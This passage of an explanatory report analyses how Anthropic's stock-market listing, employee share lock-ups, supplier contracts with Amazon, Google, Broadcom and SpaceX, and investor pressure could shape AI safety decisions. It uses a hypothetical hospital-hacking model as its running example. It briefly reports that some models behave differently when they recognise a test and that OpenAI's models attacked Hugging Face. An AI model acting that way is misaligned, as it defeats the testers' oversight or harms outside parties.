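| 15 December 2026 to 2 February 2027 | 1.3 billion, in four stages |
| After the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion, then 2.4 billion in five stages |
| After first-quarter results, or about 17 May 2027 if earlier | 3 billion, then 1.8 billion in four stages |
| After second-quarter results in 2027 | 3.1 billion, in six stages |
| After third-quarter results, or about 18 November 2027 if earlier | 1.9 billion |

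These numbers come from a version of the prospectus published before Anthropic enlarged the offering, so the final ones may differ slightly. They are also limits on sales, and holders may keep their shares. The founders and certain people bound by the same agreements can sell or transfer up to 29% of their holdings at the May stage and generally have to wait until November for the rest.

On the first day, 316 million shares were available, and employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings. The available shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price, roughly four times OpenAI's October 2025 sale. Anthropic closed that day 17.1% above its offer price, then fell in early trading the next morning as investors worried that insiders would sell, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Only about 6% of the company was trading freely, so even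 modest sales by staff could affect the price.

Employees can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its first quarterly results as a listed company, expected in early 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most of them must use a 10b5-1 plan, which fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. They can set up a plan only during a five-day window around quarterly results, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale, compared with the SEC's minimum of 30.

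Companies usually reserve such strict rules for senior managers. At many listed companies, executives tell ordinary staff less because staff might trade on what they learn. Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser to Anthropic employees, said that applying the rules more widely would make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive information with staff. That could help employees find out about dangers and challenge decisions.

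The rules also change what an employee would risk by speaking out. Suppose a tester discovers the hospital danger six weeks before a scheduled sale of their shares. The tester can't bring the sale forward, and a public warning might lower the price before it happens, so keeping quiet until after the sale would be more profitable. A tester with no sale scheduled could not arrange one while holding important information that the public did not have, and so would have to keep the shares while the news came out.

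### Does wealth make people freer?

An employee might have 100,000 vested shares, worth $8.3 million at $83 each, and 50,000 unvested shares, worth $4.15 million. If Anthropic were still private, an employee who resigned would lose the unvested shares and have to wait for a tender offer to sell the rest. Once the shares are listed and the lock-up has ended, they can sell the vested shares before leaving. Even after tax, the money would probably pay for several years of unpaid work, a new company or a legal fight.

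But suppose the employee stays and publicly warns about a model, and the share price falls by 10%. If they have sold nothing, their vested shares lose $830,000. If they have sold 45%, they lose about $457,000. The listing therefore ties employees most closely to the share price in its first few months, when they can see the value of their shares every day but have sold few of them. They should have less at stake during 2027 if they sell.

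New employees will receive shares at the market price, and almost all of those shares will be unvested at first. A long-serving researcher could resign with millions of dollars while a newer colleague still needed three more years to earn most of a grant. This difference would make another revolt like the one at OpenAI harder to organise, because OpenAI's staff faced the same emergency at once and most had shares that depended on the outcome.

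Anthropic also has enough money to persuade many people to stay. A $1 million bonus for each of its 5,300 employees would cost $5.3 billion, or about 4% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in September, according to The Tech Portal. But such bonuses would do little to change the mind of an employee who already had enough money and believed that a model would shut down hospitals.

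### Giving the money away

Some Anthropic employees intend to give their wealth to charity, which could give them influence long after they leave. TechCrunch estimates that they have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Anthropic adds three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees and one for each donated by newer employees. TechCrunch puts the company's contribution at about $53 billion, or $2.30 for every dollar from staff. If the estimates are correct, longer-serving employees made almost two-thirds of the pledges by value.

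The money could pay for research and for organisations that scrutinise AI companies. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of it will go to AI safety research and groups connected to effective altruism. Employees could therefore fund a stronger outside check on Anthropic than they could provide from within. But organisations that expect donations from Anthropic's staff may avoid criticising the company harshly, or favour technical research over campaigns for strict regulation.

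The matching scheme also gives generous employees a reason to care about the share price. If a long-serving employee pledges $1 million and receives a three-to-one match, charities are due to get shares worth $4 million. A 10% fall in the share price would cost those charities $400,000. An employee who expected no personal profit might still hesitate to publish a warning if they thought the money would save lives.

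The amount of money that will reach charities is uncertain. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have given away most of their fortunes, although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have already moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they will not personally profit from it.

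### If AI can do the researchers' work

Automation could reduce employees' power whatever happens to their shares. A threat to resign works only if the company needs the people making it. Pessimists argued in early 2026 that safety researchers might remain scarce for only another 12 to 18 months, because AI models were taking over more of their work. On this view, a listing makes the problem worse by adding investors who want faster growth just as the staff who might object become easier to replace.

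Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers with similar skills, and AI learns to do 40% of their work. If 400 of them then walked out, the remaining 600 could still produce as much as before. But more than 90% of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave during its revolt, and a walkout on that scale would still cripple the laboratory. By the same calculation, AI would have to do over 90% of the work before the laboratory could lose that many people and maintain its old output.

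Researchers do not all have similar skills, though, and partial automation could make some of them more powerful. If AI wrote nearly all the code but only 20 people could reliably judge whether a new training method worked, those 20 could delay the whole laboratory's work. They could also agree on a demand more easily than 700 people could. They would lose this power only when AI could also do the remaining work.

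According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to develop better AI, and the company warns investors that it will lose to rivals if it cannot. Success would therefore reduce its own researchers' power, including that of researchers who own its shares.

Safety researchers may have less power than colleagues who make models more capable, because a company can sell a model without much of their work. Their influence depends partly on whether the most sought-after researchers share their concerns and would leave with them. But safety work may be harder to hand over to AI. Some models already behave differently when they recognise a test, so a company that used one model to check another could miss a danger in both. Until the company could trust those checks, it would need human testers to investigate the hospital-breaking model, and they could refuse to approve its release.

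## How do large investors and suppliers influence a laboratory with few votes?

A laboratory that replaces some of its researchers with AI needs more computing power to run that AI. A few large companies sell most of this computing power, and several of them also own big stakes in the laboratories they supply. These stakes carry few votes or none, so the companies influence the laboratories mainly through contracts.

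### Why Amazon and Google have no votes

Amazon held about 14.7% of Anthropic after its listing and Google held about 13.7%, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Together they own more than twice as much as the seven co-founders, but all their shares are Class N stock. Mint's *Explained* reports that Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board and cannot send an observer.

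Both companies invested largely through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year they invested. The offer price of $83 was about 40 times the lower conversion price.

Amazon could own 23.8% of Anthropic if it converted all its notes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, but it chose to keep a 12% cap on its ownership. Its 14.7% stake could still be within the cap if the two percentages are based on different share counts. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are about 11.4% of the roughly 16.9 billion that would exist if all of Anthropic's notes and employee awards became stock.

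Competition law gives both sides a reason to prefer non-voting shares, because Amazon and Google sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's. In the United States, a company buying a large block of voting stock must usually notify the competition authorities and wait before completing the purchase, but this rule does not apply to non-voting stock. The Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law, also generally forbids one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Google had not gained the "material influence" over Anthropic that would have let the authority review the investment as a merger.

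An investor without votes can still have a lot of influence. In January 2025 staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The partnerships gave the cloud companies shares of revenue and certain rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The staff warned that such partnerships could affect other companies' access to computing power.

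Amazon and Google could not weaken the founders' control much by selling their shares. Outside buyers would get votes with those shares, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the vote. If both companies sold everything and the founders kept their own stock, the founders' voting power would fall only from about 61% to about 58%.

### What the contracts require

Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments run until 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. The table shows some of the largest, using figures from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Mint, and Cape Fear Advisors' newsletter *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). The amounts come from different versions of the prospectus, so they do not add up to the total.

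| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Commitment | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud services, Trainium chips | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Google | Cloud services, TPU chips | At least $111.1 billion by July 2033 | No, and it must pay for any shortfall |
| Microsoft | Cloud services | $31.4 billion by May 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
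| Broadcom | Leased chips and equipment | About $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Nvidia chips in data centres | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

If Anthropic bought only $80 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would still owe the remaining $30 billion of its commitment. Spread evenly, its minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft come to about $2.6 billion a month. Anthropic would owe this money even if it held back the model that can break into hospital networks and earned nothing from it. The suppliers could therefore put pressure on Anthropic to release the model without asking it to.

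Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers and take a cut of those sales, which brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, but only 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. If their contracts let them refuse a particular model, the three companies could keep the hospital-breaking model out of their clouds, though Anthropic could still sell it directly.

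Suppliers also lend Anthropic money, often on terms that favour their own equipment. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion, paying $5 billion each time Anthropic reaches a target for computing capacity. Google and AMD, a chipmaker that competes with Nvidia, tie some of their funding to leases or to the installation of their hardware.

Broadcom's loan could become the most expensive. It lets Anthropic cover lease payments with up to $42 billion in convertible notes at 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. Broadcom's stake could therefore grow most when Anthropic is struggling, because a lower share price would give it more shares. The full amount would convert into about 595 million shares, or 4% of the company, at a share price of $83, and into more than 1.2 billion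 shares, or over 8%, at $40.

But Broadcom would also lose money if Anthropic failed. In October, lenders agreed to finance $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom must cover the difference. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would owe $14 billion.

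Amazon has even more to lose, and would hurt its own shareholders if it cut Anthropic off. Its Anthropic holding, including unconverted notes, was worth $386 billion in early December, or 13.6% of Amazon's market value, according to Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares*. The lock-up prevents Amazon from selling most of the holding for up to a year.

### Microsoft's licence at OpenAI

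Microsoft owns about 23% of OpenAI, but its licence to OpenAI's technology may matter more than its shares. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI achieves AGI before then. It also receives part of OpenAI's revenue. If most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave again, as they did in 2023, Microsoft could still sell products based on the existing models.

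Microsoft has also given up some of its influence. It left its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership, and in the 2025 agreement it gave up the right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts first. That agreement kept OpenAI's service for software developers exclusive to Microsoft's cloud, but the companies relaxed this restriction in 2026.

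### Renting computing power from a rival

SpaceX is an unusual supplier for Anthropic because it is a direct competitor and one man controls it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built to train its own model, Grok. The deal soon grew to include part of a second site, Colossus II. According to SpaceX's June prospectus, the price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and after the first three months either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

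Musk said SpaceX had asked for a short commitment and might need the computing power back "if compute gets super tight", according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*.

The companies have since changed the terms. Anthropic's October prospectus describes several agreements worth up to $120.5 billion. Payments will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. Either side can still cancel with 90 days' notice, but only after non-cancellable periods that end in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another. The first could therefore end in April at the earliest, and the second around the end of May.

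SpaceX would lose a great deal of revenue by ending the deal. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, almost half of SpaceX's total revenue if the rest stayed the same.

In June SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models. It had a reason to say so, because it would have had to file the contracts publicly if its business depended substantially on them, as Cape Fear Advisors points out. SpaceX might also struggle to use Colossus 1 itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres.

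Anthropic would save about $37 billion a year by leaving, but it would lose computing power it badly needs. It says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. After signing the first SpaceX deal, it immediately raised the usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026). The full monthly payments to SpaceX would be about twice what Anthropic spent each month on all its computing in the first half of 2026.

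Anthropic usually buys capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so 90 days would give it little time to find a replacement. It might find one if another company had a large, partly idle data centre, as SpaceX did in May. Whether the clause is riskier for Anthropic or for the other party therefore depends on how scarce computing power is at the time.

| | If computing power is scarce | If computing power is plentiful |
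|---|---|---|
| SpaceX ends the deal | It can use the chips for Grok or find another customer | It loses $3.1 billion a month and may not find another customer |
| Anthropic ends the deal | It loses capacity that it may be unable to replace | It stops paying $3.1 billion a month and can rent elsewhere for less |

Musk would have the stronger position in a shortage, and he has said that a shortage might make him want the capacity back. He could also threaten to give notice unless Anthropic paid more. A 20% increase would cost Anthropic about $620 million a month, and Anthropic would probably pay if losing the capacity would cost it more. Demanding that Anthropic delay a model that competed with Grok would be much riskier, because an agreement between rivals to hold back products could break antitrust law.

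Musk's opinion of Anthropic has also changed quickly. He once said it was "doomed to become the opposite of its name", but in May he said its senior staff had impressed him, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026). If he turned against Anthropic again and gave notice to end the deal, SpaceX's other shareholders could not outvote him, even if they thought he was giving up the company's best customer.

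### Who bought the $26 billion of extra shares

Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of Class N shares directly to seven technology companies at the offer price. Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*. AMD bought $2.5 billion; Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory-chip maker Micron bought $1 billion each; and TSMC Partners, part of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, bought $500 million. At $83 a share, the seven companies bought about 313 million shares, or 2.4% of Anthropic.

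Some investors worry about circular financing, in which a supplier gives a customer money that the customer then spends on the supplier's products. The placement fits that description, but it is small compared with what Anthropic has promised to spend. Google put in $10 billion and is due at least $111.1 billion from Anthropic. Google had also already agreed to buy up to $20 billion of convertible notes, and under a March agreement each dollar it spent in the placement reduced that amount by a dollar, so its purchase was not entirely new support.

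The analyst Dan Ives thinks the identity of these investors may matter more than the money, because Anthropic's suppliers now benefit from its success. Nvidia, for example, could favour Anthropic when chips are scarce. But Nvidia has committed $30 billion to OpenAI, three times what it put into the placement, so it has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over its biggest rival.

### SoftBank and state funds

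SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, owns 13% of OpenAI but cannot appoint any of its directors. It has more influence as a source of money for future projects. OpenAI expects to share the cost of Stargate, its $500 billion infrastructure plan, with SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund. If SoftBank or MGX refused to pay for the next data centre, OpenAI would have to find the money elsewhere or build less.

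MGX also owns shares in OpenAI, although Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* gives no figure for its stake. Singapore's state fund GIC has reportedly invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic's prospectus names holders of less than 5% only if they sold shares in the offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. A 5% stake was worth about $55 billion at the offer price, so a foreign government could own tens of billions of dollars in shares without being named in the prospectus.

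Dario Amodei has acknowledged that such investors can gain influence without formal rights. In a memo to staff that leaked in July 2025, he discussed raising money from Gulf states and wrote that the hope of further investment could give them some soft power over Anthropic. A listing should reduce this influence, because a company that can sell shares to the public depends less on any one fund.

### Does the money from a listing reduce dependence?

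Anthropic says the money from its public offering could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding. The offering raised $81.3 billion, slightly more than the $77 billion in financing that Broadcom, Google and Amazon had offered. Anthropic can now turn down Broadcom's loan if the terms look bad and sell more listed shares instead.

But Anthropic was not short of cash before the listing. Thezvi points out that it still had most of the $141.1 billion it had raised by June. In September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice its commitments for the next twelve months. It rented data centres from a rival anyway, because it could not get enough computing power elsewhere.

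The offering also covers only about 9% of the $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend. Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once fully delivered, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about one and a half times the company's annualized third-quarter revenue. As Anthropic prepared to list, the most it could owe SpaceX rose from $84.5 billion in the September draft of the prospectus to $120.5 billion in October. Anthropic plans to use some of the new money for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tribune's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft among seven firms committing USD 26 billion to Anthropic* (2026).

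Anthropic plans to rely less on suppliers that compete with it. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and pays other companies for buildings, power and maintenance, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. This would reduce its need for Amazon's and Google's cloud services. But many of the leased chips are TPUs, which Google designs with Broadcom's help, so Anthropic would still depend on Google's technology and would owe more to Broadcom and its lenders.

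The listing has given Anthropic more choice about who funds it, but most of what it raises will probably go to the same few suppliers. It could now afford to replace SpaceX's data centres, but if Musk gave notice during a chip shortage, it would still have only 90 days to find replacement chips.

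## Does a stock-market listing change how a laboratory behaves?

A stock-market listing can influence a laboratory's decisions even when public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, as at SpaceX and Anthropic. If enough shareholders sell, the share price falls, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and pay its staff. Shareholders can also sue if executives mislead them.

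A listing could matter most for safety decisions, because they often cost money. Legal experts interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) said commercial demands could impair a company's judgment about decisions that might hurt its share price, such as holding back a risky model.

### What a three-month delay would cost

Suppose Anthropic plans to release the hospital-breaking model in early February 2027 but postpones it until May for more tests, and that the model would have earned $3 billion in those three months. The effect on the share price would depend mainly on what investors expected to happen afterwards. The table starts from a market value of $1.2 trillion, the figure for the second day of trading in The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), and assumes that investors discount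 future profits by 10% a year.

| What investors expect | Fall in Anthropic's market value |
|---|---|
| Anthropic loses $3 billion of sales and nothing else | At most $3 billion, or 0.25% |
| All future profits arrive three months late | About $28 billion, or 2.4% |
| A rival permanently takes a tenth of future profits | $120 billion, or 10% |

Anthropic could limit the damage by persuading investors that the delay was temporary. That would be hard if describing the danger would help attackers, or if a competitor released a similar model in the meantime. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

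The delay would also affect the next quarterly results. Anthropic earned $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*, and about $16.9 billion of that came in the third quarter. Analysts forecast each quarter's revenue and would notice a missing $3 billion. Executives who wanted to meet the forecast could release the model in early March, with the tests half finished.

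Investors already expect a lot of Anthropic, which was valued at about 40 times its previous year's sales on its second day of trading. Seaport Research, which advises investors, called it an "incredible company" but said it would need much higher growth over the next two years to justify that valuation, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Sinks 10% On First Full-Day Of Trading Post Nasdaq Debut*. The investment bank William Blair was more optimistic.

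### Raising money and paying staff

When a company's share price falls, it has to issue more shares to raise the same amount. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic would need to issue about 241 million shares to raise $20 billion. If the delay cut the price by 10%, it would need to issue about 268 million. The extra 27 million shares are only about 0.2% of the company, so a modest fall would hardly matter.

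Anthropic also has little need to sell more shares soon. The banks that ran its offering used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Shares Fall 8.77 Percent A Day After Nasdaq Stock Debut*. Another $26 billion came from the private sale to technology companies. A low share price would do more harm if it lasted for years while large payments to suppliers came due. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic would then get less money for each new share it sold.

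Staff pay is more sensitive to the share price than fundraising is. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. A 10% fall would cost them about $23 billion on paper, or an average of $4.4 million each. Replacing all of that loss with new shares at the lower price would take about 311 million shares, more than ten times the extra number in the fundraising example. Anthropic would not have to replace the full amount, but it might have to offer more to researchers whom competitors were trying to hire.

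### Suing over misleading statements

Shareholders could win a lawsuit over the delay only if Anthropic had misled them about it, for example by promising a February release after managers had decided to postpone it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. That warning would make it harder for investors to claim that a pause had surprised them.

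A general warning offers less protection once the problem has happened. In 2018 Google discovered a software flaw that had exposed the personal data of users of its social network, Google+, and decided not to announce it. Alphabet then told investors in its quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. Shareholders sued when the flaw became public. An appeals court let some of their claims proceed in 2021, and Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million in 2024. Page and Brin's voting majority did not protect Alphabet from the suit, though the payment was small for a company of its size.

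The threat of a lawsuit gives executives a reason to be honest about a danger, even if the share price puts pressure on them to hurry. This threat is weaker at SpaceX because its bylaws ban class actions.

### The first days of trading

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17. They closed at $88.65 the next day. On 24 November they fell as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91, below the offer price, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026).

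None of this shows that investors punish caution. Mint's *Anthropic shares tumble 10% after blockbuster IPO, erase debut gains* attributed the early fall to industry-wide worries, including whether AI spending would pay off and what would happen at Nvidia after its longtime chief executive was ousted. Nvidia's shares fell about 6% on Anthropic's second day of trading, and AMD's more than 8%.

That explanation doesn't work for 23 November, when Anthropic's shares fell while those of companies that build AI infrastructure rose sharply. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) pointed to Anthropic's governance and the supply of shares that could come onto the market. Investors had known about both since the prospectus came out, and a few days of prices cannot show which mattered more.

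The weeks before the listing offer a better clue about how investors view delays. In October, Anthropic revealed that it had paused the first stage of training a new flagship model for more than a month because it wanted stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Investors still asked for seven times as many shares as were on sale, and Anthropic raised both the size and the price of the offering. But its revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 13 times what it had been a year earlier, which made the delay easier to forgive. Investors might react differently to an open-ended pause that began after they had bought their shares.

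Index funds automatically buy the shares in a stock index, and the research firm Intropic estimates that they could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of 2026. These funds would not sell if Anthropic postponed a model, so the share price would depend more on investors who can choose whether to hold the shares.

### Altman's postponement and Amodei's promise

OpenAI sent the SEC a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026, shortly after Anthropic did, but in September Altman ruled out a listing that year. He told Fortune that it would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public because of "everything happening with safety", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to list (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He said OpenAI first had to work out what safety would require and how the industry and governments could cooperate.

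Altman's reasons are consistent with a concern that shareholders would interfere with safety work, though he did not say they would in the remarks Fortune published. OpenAI had paused some of its training after its models attacked Hugging Face, and a listed company would have had to explain such a pause to investors while its share price moved every day.

OpenAI may also have had less flattering reasons to delay its listing. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, wondered whether AI executives find it easier to discuss apocalyptic fears than present concerns. OpenAI would also have had to describe the attack, its lawsuits and its losses in detail in a public prospectus. Waiting was easier because private investors were still willing to fund the company.

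Amodei took the opposite view, arguing that the listing strengthened Anthropic's resolve by putting it in a stronger financial position. On the company's first day of trading, he said it would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reported.

The companies' future conduct could show whether each man meant what he said:

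| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: OpenAI is waiting because of safety | It makes specific safety changes before listing, and holds back risky models in the meantime | It lists as soon as AI shares recover, with the same safety arrangements |
| Amodei: Anthropic will not bend | It holds back a model while a competitor sells a similar one, and does not give in when its shares fall | It releases a model before finishing its own tests, or weakens its safety rules after a bad quarter |

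Anthropic's behaviour before the listing is a baseline for comparison. It delayed its powerful Mythos models because of the risk of hacking, and at first offered them only to people who defend computer systems. Amodei said this had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*. If so, Anthropic gave up part of its lead, but no competitor overtook it. Holding back the hospital-breaking model while OpenAI sold something similar would be a harder test.

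If Anthropic never delayed another model, outsiders might still not know whether its models had been safe or managers had overruled the testers. The outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to let into the company could help settle this if they were free to publish the testers' recommendations.

### Do markets wear down a mission?

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explained how a company could gradually lose its social aims, which they called "amoral drift", even if most shareholders wanted it to behave well.

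Suppose a bidder offers to buy a laboratory at a premium and plans to abandon its safety rules. One shareholder would make $8,300 by selling to the bidder. She would pay $50,000 to keep the rules if the choice were hers alone, but she has only a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome. In general, she sells if:

g > p × h

Here g is her gain from selling, p is the probability that her decision determines the outcome, and h is how much she would pay to prevent the harm. In this case p × h is five cents, so she sells. If everyone reasons this way, the bidder wins even though every shareholder wanted to keep the rules. Directors who fear such a bid may drop the rules to keep their jobs. Directors may also drop the rules when there is no bidder, because they believe the law requires them to maximise the share price.

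Hart and Zingales suggested several defences: writing the mission into the charter, giving insiders extra votes, and creating a board like a charitable foundation's. Anthropic has a version of each. No bidder can buy control of Anthropic or SpaceX without their founders' support, so the takeover threat that Hart and Zingales' argument depends on is almost absent.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that these defences guard against the wrong people. Its main concern is "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own valuable stakes in a laboratory and whose work or computing power it cannot do without. An ordinary shareholder can only vote or sell, whereas employees can leave and a cloud company can cut off the servers. The article's main example is OpenAI's 2023 crisis, in which the staff and Microsoft had a lot of money at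 stake.

On this account, a laboratory can drift before it goes public, since OpenAI was private in 2023 and still is. According to the article, becoming a public benefit corporation probably would not have prevented the drift either. The article acknowledges that its explanation of the crisis is speculative. OpenAI's staff had other reasons to want Altman back.

Nobody can outvote the founders of Alphabet or Meta. When Google listed in 2004, its motto was "Don't be evil." By 2011 the FTC had accused it of deceiving users about their privacy, and in 2012 Google paid a then-record $22.5 million penalty in a second privacy case, the Los Angeles Times notes. It settled both cases without admitting wrongdoing. Its founders, Page and Brin, could have accepted lower profits without fear of removal, so a takeover threat cannot explain Google's conduct. Two privacy cases are weak evidence that Google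 had abandoned its whole mission, though, and the motto was too vague to rule out much.

Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022. In October an investor, Brad Gerstner, publicly urged Zuckerberg to cut staff and spend less on the metaverse, his planned virtual world. Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs the following month. But he kept spending on virtual reality, and the operating loss of the division responsible for it grew from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023. Zuckerberg blamed the job cuts on overhiring and weak revenue, so the share price may not have been the cause. If it was, he responded by cutting costs elsewhere while protecting the project he cared about most. A founder with the same power could protect safety work in a slump if he cared about it as much as Zuckerberg cared about virtual reality.

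Anthropic's trust could resist financial pressure even if the founders no longer wanted to. But NPR reports that shareholders can dissolve the trust if all seven co-founders agree and a majority of the voting shareholders approve. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could together neutralise the trustees in a dispute over a delay. A falling share price would give both groups a shared financial reason to do this. By NPR's account, however, any one founder could block the dissolution by refusing.

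### What happened to inventors at other companies

A listing might also change the kind of research a company does. Shai Bernstein studied this in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) by comparing American companies that went public with companies that filed to do so but then withdrew. Simply comparing listed companies with private ones would have been misleading, because companies may choose to list just after their best inventions.

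Those groups could still differ, since weaker companies might be more likely to withdraw. Bernstein therefore used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing. Companies are more likely to withdraw if the market falls in that period, but a brief fall should not otherwise affect the quality of their inventions years later. Among companies that filed in the same year, these movements made listing partly a matter of chance.

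Going public reduced the quality of a company's patents by roughly 40% over the next five years, measured by how often later patents cited them. The number of patents did not fall in the same way. Skilled inventors became more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less influential work. Listed companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying technology from other businesses.

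The decline was smaller when the chief executive also chaired the board. Bernstein took this as a sign that managers without a secure position avoid risky research because they fear losing their jobs if it fails. Musk holds both positions at SpaceX and cannot lose either against his will, so the decline might be smaller there.

Most of Bernstein's companies filed to go public in the 1980s and 1990s and were tiny compared with today's laboratories. Patents are also a poor measure of AI research, which companies often publish as papers or keep secret. The finding about departures probably applies best to AI laboratories, because Anthropic's researchers will soon be able to sell enough shares to afford to leave. SpaceX's plan to buy Cursor with new shares also resembles the shift towards buying technology that Bernstein found, although one deal is weak evidence.

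The study does not directly address safety. A company that pursued fewer novel ideas might develop dangerous abilities more slowly, but it might also neglect safety research that would take years to produce results and might never earn money.

Bernstein's comparison is hard to repeat with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both filed in June and only Anthropic listed, but OpenAI chose to wait and gave safety as the reason. If OpenAI turns out to be more cautious than Anthropic in 2027, the concerns that made it postpone could explain the difference just as well as Anthropic's listing.

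### What the prospectuses revealed

Before Anthropic published its prospectus, outsiders had to piece together its finances. In June the share marketplace Augment tried to do this in a piece called *Anthropic's S-1*, using company announcements, investor materials and SpaceX's filing. Augment found a reported chip lease of about $36 billion. Anthropic's prospectus later listed more than four times that amount in leases from Broadcom alone, though Anthropic may have signed some of them after June.

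SpaceX's prospectus had already revealed how much Anthropic was paying SpaceX to rent data centres, and the targets that Musk must meet to earn more shares. Cousins cites research by Deutsche Bank, which expected listings to "finally illuminate the business models" of companies that had disclosed little while private.

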